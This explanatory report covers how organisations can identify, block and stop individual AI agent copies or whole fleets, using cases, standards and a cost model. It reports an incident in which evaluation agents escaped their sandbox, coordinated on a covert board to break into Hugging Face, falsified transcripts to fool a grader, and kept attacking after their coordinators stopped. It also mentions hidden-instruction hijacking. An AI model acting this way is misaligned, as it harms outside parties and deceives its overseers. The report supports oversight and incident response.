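At first, with about 285 transcripts, they could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to six. OpenAI estimated that the initial transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. In mid-August, about a month after the attack, it provided more, bringing the total to about 1,300.

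The investigators then drew 100 messages at random, excluding file transfers. They traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six to an agent but not to an exact action. They found no author for the last one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that a name usually referred to one agent throughout, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

Two of the six came from an agent whose sandbox had reset. The reset returned the agent's memory to an earlier state and removed everything since then from its transcript. The agent later found messages under its name that it didn't remember sending. By the definition used here, the same instance sent them, but no one could have confirmed that from its memory or transcript.

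The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the current time. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but an estimate could be hours off where an agent had rarely seen the time. The estimates are good enough to reconstruct the general course of events, but not always to establish which of two agents acted first.

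Agents had trouble with identity too. On July 13, one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unintended action. A different agent noted in its reasoning that anyone could post under any name. Agents then began creating keys and signing their messages. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages.

The agents had in effect built their own proof of possession. A valid signature showed that the sender held the same key as before, but only the agent's own claim connected the key to a particular run. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

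### Falsified transcripts and other gaps

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that an agent had falsified to show a command or result that differed from what really happened. The agents were trying to fool an automated grader, which they wrongly believed would read the transcripts. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they acknowledge that they might have missed subtler ones.

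Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts the company saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. These statements seem to conflict, but both can be true if the graders and monitors use a different record. Neither account establishes whether they do.

An investigator with a correct run ID could know exactly which agent produced a transcript and still be wrong about what that agent did, because the transcript itself may be untruthful. If the package service had kept its own log with an identity for each run, investigators could have compared that log with the transcripts. This is an inference, and it assumes that agents with administrator access couldn't also have changed the service's log.

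Wijk and colleagues list several other limits:

- They estimate that their data captures a little over 90% of the activity on the board. Some transcripts end early, and agents also communicated elsewhere.
- OpenAI copied the board's contents on July 20, by which time agents had gained access that might have let them edit or delete messages. The investigators saw attempts to do so but no successes.
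- They relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. They found errors in its work and can't rule out that it misled them.
- OpenAI chose the period they studied, June 26 to July 13, and could redact their report. The later activity on OpenAI's own systems was outside their scope.

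### Would separate identities have led to an earlier stop?

Neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators tested what would have happened with separate identities, so the answer has to be inferred from the timeline.

Investigators would almost certainly have traced each message to its source sooner if every run had needed its own credential to use the package service. The service's log would have linked each message to a run as soon as the agent wrote it, so investigators wouldn't have had to search a thousand transcripts. The names on the board and the impersonation would also have mattered less.

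There was also a period when a narrow stop might have been practical. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, and after six hours, 76 had. If responders had noticed the board that night, more than two days before the break-in at Hugging Face, they could have stopped those runs and left tens of thousands of others going.

Agents regained internet access just after midnight on July 8, but nobody was looking, and the alert that led to a stop came eleven and a half days later. Responders then took about five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. Even if separate identities had eliminated those hours, the time from regained access to the first stops would have been only about 2% shorter.

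Separate identities might also have helped with detection. Between July 7 and 13, agents wrote more than 1.1 million entries to the main board, or over 900 per participant. Most entries were pieces of files. An account for each run would have made this behaviour conspicuous. But the agents were supposed to use the service to fetch packages, so an alert for unexpected writes could have exposed the board without identifying individual agents.

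OpenAI has since found that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The system didn't cover these tests at the time. Because such a monitor reads the reasoning of a particular run, its alert should also identify the run to stop, even if all the runs share a credential.

The events of June 27 are harder to reconcile with the idea that anonymity caused the delay. Responders had traced the activity to one evaluation and could presumably have stopped it, but they judged that this wasn't necessary. Knowing the names of the individual agents might have allowed a smaller, less disruptive stop, which staff might have been readier to order. However, no customers depended on the internal test, and stopping it would mainly have wasted computing time and delayed results. Responders seem to have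 let it continue because they didn't realise how serious the behaviour was. OpenAI now requires responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also developing tools to halt whole groups of evaluation runs.

### Would stopping single copies have been enough?

On July 12, at around 01:30 UTC, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' analysis had classed as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process killed the agents. Nobody has said that it was a deliberate response.

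Activity on the board fell sharply afterwards, but the intrusion continued. Later that day, the remaining agents collected more of Hugging Face's credentials, and early on July 13 they copied private source code. They could use the access and instructions that other agents had already shared. Hugging Face ended the intrusion that day by revoking credentials and closing off its systems.

The incident was an accident rather than an experiment, and fewer agents may well have done less damage. But it suggests that removing the ringleaders would not have stopped the attack unless someone had also removed what they left for the others.

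The restart on July 7 is further evidence against relying on stopping individual agents. The rebuild had erased the old board, so agents in the new runs had no messages to follow, but they built another board within about a day. OpenAI's later review found that the research model's training had rewarded similar behaviour. Over one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication also became more common. A fault learned in training is in the weights that every copy shares, so stopping one copy does not remove it from the others.

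Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon took part. A responder stopping agents one at a time would have had to keep up with new agents joining, and some agents were willing to risk their own runs to help the others.

Still, the shared weights don't fully explain the agents' behavior. Of the tens of thousands of agents that started the tests, only about 1,200 used the board, which is at most about 6%. A few agents found the board, judged the activity wrong and declined to take part. The behavior appeared mainly when agents worked for a long time on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

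A responder could have halted every run on the 198 unsolved tasks as a cohort, which would probably have stopped most of the board's users while leaving the other 700 tasks running. This would have required a record of which task each run was working on, but not a separate credential for each run. Somebody would also have had to notice the pattern, which OpenAI reported only after the incident. The package service would have remained open to any agent that got stuck on one of the other 700 tasks.

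## Recognising and blocking one agent from outside the organisation that runs it

The purchasing copies also visit other suppliers' websites to compare prices. Suppose copy 614 gets stuck in a loop and sends one of these suppliers 50 searches a second, which slows the site for everybody. The supplier wants to block copy 614 but keep serving the other 999 copies, because they bring in orders.

The purchasing company's internal run numbers and certificates don't help the supplier. As South points out, systems like SPIFFE depend on control of the infrastructure that a program runs on. The operator of an outside website can't see that infrastructure, so the supplier can use only what arrives with each request.

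### What a website can block

| What the site blocks | What it identifies | Harmless traffic the block can stop | How the block can miss copy 614 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP address | A connection to the internet | Other copies behind the same gateway, and strangers who share the address | The copy restarts on another machine |
| User-Agent string | The name a program gives itself | Every program that uses the name | The copy sends another name |
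| User account | One customer | All copies working for that customer | The copy browses without logging in |
| OAuth token | One grant of access at one service | Any copies that share the token | The copy gets a new token or uses another service |
| Operator's signature | Whoever publishes the signing key | Every agent that signs under the same web address | The copy sends unsigned requests |

IP addresses are the easiest identifiers to block and among the least precise. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the confusion on cloud platforms, where the platform publishes an address as its own and a company that rents the address publishes it again as its agent's. User-Agent strings are no better, because anyone can copy one. Some agents also run inside an ordinary browser and use the browser's name so that pages display properly.

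An account or token is more reliable but works only at the service that issued it. If the supplier revokes copy 614's token, the copy can move to another supplier, which cannot connect it to the first supplier's complaint. Some agents operate a browser through their user's login. South considers it nearly impossible to tell these agents' actions from the user's, so blocking the account would lock out the user as well.

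### An ID for each instance

In 2024, Chan and colleagues proposed giving AI instances IDs that other organisations could recognise. Each ID has an identifier and attributes. In their simplest design, the identifier is a code for the AI system followed by a code for the instance. The supplier could then block copy 614 by its whole identifier or, if many copies misbehaved, block every copy of the system by the first part.

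The attributes in an instance's ID can be any useful information about the instance, such as its past incidents, its instructions or the company that runs it. Some apply only to that instance, while others apply to every instance of the system. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a document describing the system, a database of its incidents, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants.

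One of Chan and colleagues' hypothetical cases resembles that of copy 614. An agent that makes recommendations to its user malfunctions and starts to spam discussion forums and overload other services. Each service blocks the agent's ID and reports it to the company that runs the agent. Because the reports all contain the same ID, the company can see that they all concern one agent and shut it down. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the company might instead ignore the reports.

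The links between ancestors and descendants also matter when a user's agent starts several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, to make scam calls. The telephone service stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call. After victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues note that the police could also ask internet providers to trace IP addresses, so the agent IDs might only save time.

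This works only if a website can trust that an ID belongs to the agent presenting it. An attacker might tamper with a genuine ID on its way to the website, but the encryption websites already use should prevent this. An attacker might also forge an ID and claim that a well-known company issued it. If companies sign the IDs they issue, a website can detect the forgery.

Stopping an attacker from using one agent's genuine ID for another agent is harder. Checking the company's signature on the ID doesn't help, because the signature is valid. The ID has to be tied to the particular request or output it comes with. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that ties information about a file's origin to the file itself, as a possible model.

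An ID can pass all these checks and still contain mistakes. OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 by April 2024 without updating the document that described the system, so an ID linking to that document would have been genuine but out of date.

Chan and colleagues recommend only "limited experimentation", mainly where agents make large payments or contact people. A service could limit how many requests it accepts from agents without IDs, but should still serve them. This caution seems right, because the paper's cases are hypothetical and the researchers are unsure about the wider effects on society.

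In their 2025 paper, Chan and colleagues add that IDs are useful only if other parties recognise them, whereas a company can benefit from approving its own agents' actions even if nobody else does the same. They also describe a cruder tool, the agent channel, a separate entrance through which AI agents use a service. During an incident, the supplier could close that entrance and keep its website open to people. This would block all 1,000 purchasing copies and everyone else's agents, but the supplier wouldn't have to identify any of them.

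### Signed web requests

The closest thing to a working version of agent IDs on the open web is Web Bot Auth, a method of signing automated requests. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, wrote the current draft, which is now a document of an IETF working group. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The request includes the web address, a fingerprint of the key and an expiry time.
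3. The website fetches the public key from the address, checks the signature and stores the key for later requests.
4. If the signature is valid, the website treats the address as the sender's identity, which it can log, slow down or block.

The draft proposes that every request carry a signature made with a key owned by the bot's "provider", meaning its operator. An operator that wants websites to tell two of its agents apart should give them separate keys and addresses, so an identity can stand for a type of agent as well as an operator. Nothing requires a separate identity for each instance, and all 1,000 purchasing copies would normally sign under the same address.

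The draft recommends a unique key pair for each "automated client", which might mean each running copy. Separate keys wouldn't be enough for the supplier, because the identity is the address, not the key. The supplier could also check the key's fingerprint, but it would lose track of the copy whenever the operator replaced the key. The draft also recommends that websites limit how many keys they accept from one address, and a list of 1,000 keys might exceed that limit.

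Singh's *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (2026) describes the same problem among small operators that publish their keys through a shared host. At least one widely used checking service treats all the keys at an address as a single agent, so abuse by one operator can affect the rest. Singh recommends a separate address for each operator, though the proposal has no official standing at the IETF. The purchasing company could give each copy its own address, such as `run-614.agents.shop.example`. The supplier would then have to fetch a key from each of 1,000 addresses, many of which would be out of use within minutes.

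Adding the run number to the signed part of the request would take less work. The draft allows an agent to sign extra information, so the supplier could block "run 614" at the company's usual address. The draft doesn't define a field for run numbers, so the two companies would have to agree on one. The supplier would also have to trust the company to number its copies honestly. That is reasonable when the fault is accidental, but not when the company is hostile.

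A related draft by Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, defines a public "card" that lists an agent's identity, purpose, expected request rate and keys. Its contents resemble the attributes in Chan and colleagues' proposal, but the card describes everything that signs under one address, which may be a thousand copies of an agent. The signing draft does not cover links between agents and their sub-agents.

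A valid signature doesn't show that the agent is honest or that anyone authorised the request. The agent may even have created the signature for a different request. The minimum signature covers the website's name and the operator's address, but not the page or the contents of the request, so anyone who obtains it can reuse it for other requests to the same website until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours and advise operators who want more protection to sign the page address as well. Singh reports that none of the checking services he observed tested for reused signatures.

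The supplier can block the company's address immediately. The company will find it harder to withdraw a stolen key from every website, because the draft has no revocation mechanism. The company can only remove the key from its published list, and websites may not see the change until they replace their stored copies. Revocation lists cause the same kind of delay. In the draft's example, a website may store the list for a day. Singh suggests storing it for only minutes for shared hosts, with a default of five minutes.

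### Ending a session and removing an identity

If one supplier blocks copy 614, the copy can still loop on the next supplier's website. To stop it at every service it can access, the purchasing company has to get other organisations to act. South distinguishes between ending an agent's session and removing its identity.

To end a session, the company's login service tells another service to stop accepting the agent's current login. A proposed protocol called OpenID Provider Commands includes an "unauthorize" instruction that does this. But the other service may still have the agent on its list of approved users. South describes such a leftover registration as a dormant threat, since somebody who regains control of the agent's identity might be able to use the registration again.

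Removing the identity is meant to be permanent. The company deletes the agent from its login service, which cancels all the agent's credentials, and then notifies every connected organisation. Each one removes the agent from its access lists and either transfers the agent's files and jobs to a new owner or shuts them down. Companies already use a standard called SCIM to remove former employees' accounts from many services. An experimental extension would cover agents too, so that one deletion request could start the same process for copy 614.

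It makes sense to end sessions first and remove identities later, as with disabling and deleting in Entra. If the company has registered all 1,000 purchasing copies with suppliers as one agent, removing that agent disconnects all of them.

Delegation makes an agent harder to recognise and to block. Suppose copy 614 asks a freight company's agent to arrange a delivery, and the freight agent books a truck from a third company. South argues that the last service in the chain should be able to verify every step back to the original user. But a service in the middle may log in to the next one with its own credentials, and South notes that the Model Context Protocol doesn't yet standardise how a tool server should do this. If the freight company uses its own account, the trucking company never receives copy 614's name, so any cancellation has to come from the freight company.

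### The Salesloft Drift breach

In August 2025, an intruder abused access that hundreds of companies had delegated to Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for those connections.

An intruder used stolen tokens to export data from many companies between August 8 and at least August 18, according to Google's notice on the breach, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (The Hacker News, 2025).

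The response widened over eight days. The table draws on Google's notice and Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025).

| Date | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce | All active tokens for Drift's connection to Salesforce |
| August 27 | Salesforce | The connection between Drift and Salesforce |
| August 28 | Salesforce | All Salesloft products' connections to Salesforce |
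| By August 28 | Google | Particular Drift Email tokens, then Drift's connection to Google Workspace |

Google's response shows that a narrower stop was technically possible. On August 9, the intruder used Drift Email tokens to read email from a very small number of accounts. Google identified the affected users and revoked the specific tokens that gave Drift Email its access. It also disabled the whole connection during the investigation, because by then it was advising customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

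It was reasonable to cut off all of Drift, since nobody could say which tokens were safe. Salesforce's decision on August 28 to disable the other Salesloft products as well is more debatable. Salesforce described it as a precaution, and Salesloft later reported that the investigation had found no evidence of more than "limited reconnaissance" in its main application's environment. Salesforce couldn't have known this on August 28, but the precaution still inconvenienced its customers. Salesforce restored the other products on September 7, ten days after disabling them, but kept Drift disconnected, according to Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Re-Enables Salesloft Integrations Except Drift Following Hacks*. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025) explains that customers then had to reconcile their data before the two systems could synchronise again.

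Giving each copy of the Drift chat agent its own name would have done little to narrow this shutdown because, according to the notices, the problem was an intruder with stolen tokens, not a faulty copy of the agent. Tying each token to a key would have been more useful, provided the intruder couldn't steal or use the keys as well.

The breach also shows how little a website can learn from addresses and program names. Of the 20 IP addresses that Larsen and colleagues list for the intruder, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses by sending their traffic through shared computers. Two of the four program names they list belong to general-purpose Python tools that many harmless programs also use.

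Revoking the Drift tokens couldn't undo everything the intruder had gained. The intruder searched the exported records for passwords and for keys to other services, such as Amazon's cloud. Each affected company had to find and replace any such secrets itself.

Salesforce still cuts off access for whole products. In June 2026, it disabled the connection to another outside product, Klue Battlecards, to protect customers (Salesforce, 2026).

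### Tracking users and targeting their agents

An ID that lets several websites report the same faulty agent also lets them compare what they know about its user. Chan and colleagues liken this to how cookies track people across websites. A personal assistant that runs for months could reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and a government could force the company that runs it to identify the user.

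Meunier and Major advise operators to avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers where possible. This advice conflicts with the shutdown case above, in which several services recognise the faulty agent by the same ID. As a compromise, the operator could give copy 614 a different random label at each website and keep a private list connecting the labels. The websites couldn't match their records, but the operator could see that five complaints were about the same copy. Users would still have to trust the operator to protect the list and answer complaints.

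IDs may also help attackers choose targets. Chan and colleagues warn that if records of agents' activity leak, attackers could identify the most valuable agents and the services they use, then plant hidden instructions on those services' websites for the agents to read. Advertisers and political groups might use similar information to influence agents in ways that are less clearly illegal.

Random labels help here too, as does showing sensitive attributes only to those who need them. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's legal identity and reveal it only when there are grounds to. South also suggests using cryptographic proofs to show that an agent has a certain permission without revealing which agent it is, though fitting these into existing standards and regulations remains difficult. To block copy 614, the supplier needs only a label that stays the same throughout the run. It doesn't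 need to know who the user is or where else the copy has been.

### Stolen and borrowed IDs

A stolen ID could lead a website to blame the wrong agent, and the agent's user may lack the expertise to show that the ID system was at fault. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that an ID shouldn't be the only evidence in an investigation, and that everyone who can see an ID should be able to find out if somebody has compromised it.

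Individual IDs at least limit the harm from a mistaken block. If the supplier wrongly blocks copy 614, the purchasing company loses only that copy's access and can restart the job under a new ID. If all 1,000 copies share an ID, someone who steals and misuses it can get them all blocked.

Dishonest operators also benefit when new IDs are easy to get, because they can replace each blocked copy with another. A website that keeps blocking copies from the same operator will eventually have to block the operator.

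Owners can also lend their IDs. Chan and colleagues expect the risk to the owner's reputation to discourage this, but an agent with a good ID could still buy something for an agent that lacks one. They compare this to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, and see no easy way to prevent it.

### Copies that nobody registers

When people download a model and run an agent on their own computers, no company issues the agent an ID or receives complaints about it. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues free security certificates to websites. Singh's shared hosts would serve a similar purpose by publishing keys for people without their own website.

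Both ideas help people who want websites to recognise their agents, but a scammer can leave requests unsigned, or abandon a blocked address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this and write that their protocol is for honest clients. They also warn websites against drawing conclusions from a missing signature, because most web requests, including those from people, are unsigned.

A website could require IDs from agents and use CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from programs, to catch agents that don't present one. But CAPTCHAs are unreliable, and agents are getting better at passing for people. The website could instead require an ID from every visitor, but then people without one would lose access too. South raises the possibility of a two-tier web in which only identified agents get full service. Chan and colleagues worry that users may have to accept tracking to avoid being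 shut out.

The case for requiring IDs is strongest at a bank, which already has to know its customers and can refuse a payment from an agent it can't identify. The case is much weaker for a public price list, because the supplier can limit searches from each IP address without knowing who is sending them. That would slow copy 614 even if it never signed a request, but it would also slow any healthy copies that share its address.

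## Choosing between stopping one copy and stopping them all

Suppose the purchasing company has traced the pallet orders to copy 614 and can stop that copy alone. Whether it should also stop the other 999 depends on why copy 614 went wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that instances of the same model can behave differently, which may justify treating them differently. But if every copy shares the cause, the others may soon place similar orders.

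### Local and shared faults

A local fault, such as a hijacked conversation or a stolen key, affects one copy. A shared fault is a defect in something many copies have in common, such as weights, instructions or a tool.

| Cause of the pallet orders | Copies at risk | Narrowest stop likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Copy 614 misread a price list | Copy 614 and any copy that has used its notes | Stop copy 614 and check its notes |
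| A thief has copy 614's key | None, but the thief can order as copy 614 | Withdraw the key |
| A supplier's page contains hidden instructions | Every copy that opens the page | Stop the copies that have read the page, and block it |
| Somebody put a mistake in this morning's instructions | Every copy started since then | Stop the morning's batch |
| The price-lookup tool returns wrong units | Every agent that uses the tool | Disable the tool |
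| The model learned a bad habit in training | Every agent that runs on those weights | Block the kind of action that goes wrong, or stop the model |

When hidden instructions hijack a copy, the instructions are in that copy's history, but the weakness that made it follow them is probably in the weights, which all the copies share. If the company stops copy 614 and sends copy 615 to the same page, copy 615 may be hijacked too. When one key is stolen, the others may also have been stolen if the thief broke into the place where the company stores them.

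### Evidence and the time it takes to gather

The times in this table are rough estimates for a company whose logs name each copy.

| Evidence | What would suggest a shared fault | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recent orders from other copies | Several copies made the same mistake | Minutes |
| Recent changes to the instructions, tools or model | A change came just before the first bad order | Minutes |
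| Records of where each key was used | Several keys turn up on an unfamiliar machine | Minutes to an hour |
| Copy 614's transcript | Nothing in its history explains the orders | Ten minutes to an hour |
| Fresh copies given the same task in a test environment | They order pallets even without the suspect price list or web page | An hour or more, since each test needs several runs |
| A review of the model's training | Training rewarded similar behaviour | Weeks |

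OpenAI published its finding about the research model's training more than five weeks after responders began stopping runs. Responders will nearly always have to choose before they have that kind of evidence.

Looking at what the other copies are doing is the quickest check, but it can miss a shared fault that few copies have shown so far. Suppose responders think there is a 10% chance that the fault is shared, and they check ten other copies and find nothing wrong. If a shared fault would have appeared in 30% of copies by now, the chance that it is shared falls to about 0.3%. If the fault appears only when a copy is given an unusual price list, and only 1% of copies have been given one, the chance falls only to about 9%.

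Waymo's driverless taxis shared a fault that few of them displayed. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes on May 18. Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. On June 8 it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all of which it believed had the defect. The seven cars were about 0.2% of those. An engineer who checked ten others that night in May would probably have found nothing wrong, because most of the cars hadn't come across a closure.

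### An illustrative model of the choice

Suppose N copies each do work worth v dollars an hour, and a pause would last t hours. The other copies share the first copy's fault with probability p. If they do, stopping only the first copy will let the others do a further H dollars of harm.

The faulty copy stops in either case, so only the other N − 1 copies matter. Stopping them costs (N − 1)vt in lost work. Leaving them running costs pH on average. The company should therefore stop them all when

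pH > (N − 1)vt.

With 1,000 copies, $5 an hour and a four-hour pause, the lost work comes to $19,980. If H is $400,000, the threshold for p is about 5%. (These figures are invented.)

At p = 1%, leaving the other copies running costs $4,000 on average, so being able to stop just one copy saves about $16,000 compared with stopping them all. At p = 10%, the expected harm is $40,000, so the company should stop every copy, and being able to stop just one saves nothing.

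The threshold falls from 50% when H is $40,000 to 0.5% when H is $4 million. Responders may know H only to within a factor of ten, so spending an hour estimating the possible damage may be more useful than spending it refining p.

If each faulty copy does about the same harm, H grows in proportion to N and the threshold stays the same. In the example, each copy would do about $400 of harm if the fault is shared, and pausing it costs $20 of work. The threshold is therefore 20 divided by 400, or 5%, whether there are 100 copies or 10,000. A larger fleet only makes a wrong choice more expensive.

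### Stopping a group or a function

The company could get most of the benefit without giving each copy its own identity. Suppose it divides the 1,000 copies into 20 groups of 50 and gives each group its own name and key. If the fault is confined to copy 614, stopping its group interrupts 49 healthy copies, while stopping every copy would interrupt 999.

The next table compares the options at p = 1%, assuming that a shared fault would do equal harm through each copy.

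| What stops | Lost work by the other copies | Expected harm from copies left running | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 614 | $0 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| Its group of 50 | $980 | About $3,800 | About $4,800 |
| All 1,000 copies | $19,980 | $0 | $19,980 |

Groups provide about 95% of the saving that individual identities would. Giving every copy its own identity would save the company about $800 more per incident. With one incident a month, that is about $9,000 a year, which may or may not cover the engineering work.

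Groups are more useful when their labels match possible causes of a problem. If each version of the instructions has its own group, and the mistake is in this morning's version, stopping that group stops every affected copy. Stopping a random group of 50 would leave most of the affected copies running.

The company could also block one function across all copies. For example, its order service could refuse any order for more than ten boxes. If large orders are 5% of the work, blocking them for four hours costs about $1,000. The block would stop the pallet orders whether the fault is local or shared, so responders could apply it before they know which. It doesn't require individual identities, but it works only if all the harm comes from one recognisable kind of action.

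### Pausing everything for half an hour

Responders can pause all the copies, look for the cause and restart the healthy ones, so they don't have to commit to a four-hour stop at the start.

Suppose a half-hour check reliably shows whether the fault is shared. Pausing the other 999 copies for that long costs about $2,500. If the fault is shared, they stay off for the remaining three and a half hours. The expected cost is about $2,700 at p = 1%, compared with $4,000 for stopping only copy 614. At p = 10%, it is about $4,200, compared with nearly $20,000 for a four-hour stop. With these figures, the short pause is the cheapest of the three options whenever p is above about 0.7%.

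Individual control is useful for restarting copies even when stopping them all was the right first step, which changes the earlier result that it saves nothing at 10%. If the check shows that the fault is local, the company wants to restart every copy except 614. With one shared password, it has to let copy 614 back in with the others or keep them all off. Restarting every copy from scratch would clear the misread price list, but it would also erase the unfinished work of 999 healthy copies.

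A short pause is a poor choice if the check is unreliable or the agents can't safely pause. Waymo decided on its recall three weeks after the incident, and a half-hour test would not have settled the matter.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, a fault that starts in one copy stays in that copy. But if copy 614 has passed bad instructions or a working password to other copies, stopping it may not end the harm, even though the others started without the fault. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents kept attacking Hugging Face after the main coordinators had stopped running.

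Responders may stop the wrong copy. If there is a 20% chance of this, and the copy causing the harm would then do another $10,000 of damage, stopping one copy costs $2,000 more on average. This lowers the threshold for stopping them all from 5% to about 4.5%. Such a mistake is less likely when stopping a group, because responders need only identify the right group.

An engineer whose only off switch costs $20,000 to use may spend an hour looking for more evidence first. In that hour, copy 614 orders another 30 pallets. If the fault is shared, the other copies do about $100,000 of damage, assuming the harm builds up evenly over four hours. A cheaper switch may be worth having even if it stops too few copies to end the harm, because people will use it sooner.

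**Uneven losses.** Stopping the thousandth copy may do much more harm than stopping the first. If half the copies stop, urgent requests can go to the other half, but if they all stop, the purchasing company may be unable to buy anything. ServiceNow, which sells software for managing agents, can map an agent to the business processes that depend on it, according to Anthony (2026), in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context*. Such a map would help the company estimate v before an incident.

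Anthony also reports that Bhakti Pitre, a ServiceNow executive, would match the response to the risk. An agent that stops producing results may only need to be paused and investigated. If hidden instructions cause an agent with a 10% discount limit to give 100% discounts, Pitre would "pull the plug". Stopping the hijacked copy is sensible, but the severity of its behaviour doesn't show whether other copies have the same fault. Copies that haven't read the hidden instructions may still be giving correct discounts.

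### OpenAI's planned shutdown tools

After the July incident, OpenAI began developing tools to find and halt evaluation runs across the company by workload type, agent type or task. Each label can cover many runs. Halting by task would have suited that incident, since most of the trouble arose on ExploitGym's unsolved tasks.

OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to an alert. Its monitoring software should notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. Responders then have 30 minutes to either show that a severe alert is false or pause the activity. If both steps happen on time, responders would pause the activity within about an hour, compared with five and a half hours on July 19.

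In the model's terms, this rule sets the threshold for p close to zero. That is reasonable for internal tests, where a pause wastes computing time and delays results but doesn't interrupt customers. The same rule would be disruptive for a service that thousands of businesses use, particularly if false alarms are common.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Assigning that authority may matter as much as the tools, since the on-call staff advised on June 27 that the evaluation could continue.

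### The order against Anthropic's models

A US export control directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all its customers. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the directive required Anthropic to get a licence before providing the models to any foreign person. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and that the company's other models kept running.

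Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. A jailbreak is usually a shared fault, since a method that works on one copy will probably work on others. The company mostly disputed the harm. In the demonstration it saw, the method found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. In the model's terms, both sides could accept a high p and still disagree about stopping, because they disagreed about H.

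The order also singled out foreign customers, although an American customer could have used the same jailbreak. Sorting customers by nationality wouldn't have fixed the model, though the government may have cared mainly about who would use the results.

Access returned in stages. By June 30 the government had authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown. Later that day, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. DW reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. A provider with a list of approved customers can immediately restrict access to that list. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls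 that check users' nationality.

### Waymo's freeway pause

Waymo's cars still had problems with construction zones after its software update. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered a closed section of Route 101 in California. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

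Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* quotes Waymo calling the events "largely isolated incidents" and its regulator, the DMV, calling them "recurrent incursions". The evidence favours a shared fault. The earlier recall was for a fault in every car capable of driverless freeway trips, and cars were still entering closures in November, though all of them had received the new software by June 29.

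Waymo also acted as though its cars might share the fault. The order applied only in California, but the company voluntarily extended the pause to its other markets while it evaluated the cars' performance, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Freeway rides stopped in all five areas that had them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

Rides on city streets continued, at more than half a million a week. The pause stopped one function, freeway driving, across the whole fleet, like an order service that refuses large orders from every copy. Waymo could easily have identified the cars involved, since it owns the fleet and has records of the software on each vehicle, but removing only those cars would have left thousands of others on the freeways with the same software.

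Stopping the whole fleet might itself have caused harm, because passengers would have gone back to human drivers. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, over more than 270 million miles. The figure calls for some caution because, as MIT researcher Bryan Reimer told Sataua, the software keeps changing. It still suggests that stopping a fleet can lead to injuries as well as lost work.

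### What the law and official guidance require

CISA and its partner agencies recommend giving each AI agent its own identity and short-lived credentials. These let responders stop one copy without stopping the rest, but responders still have to decide when stopping one is enough.

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a "high-risk" AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, so they can intervene without stopping the system.

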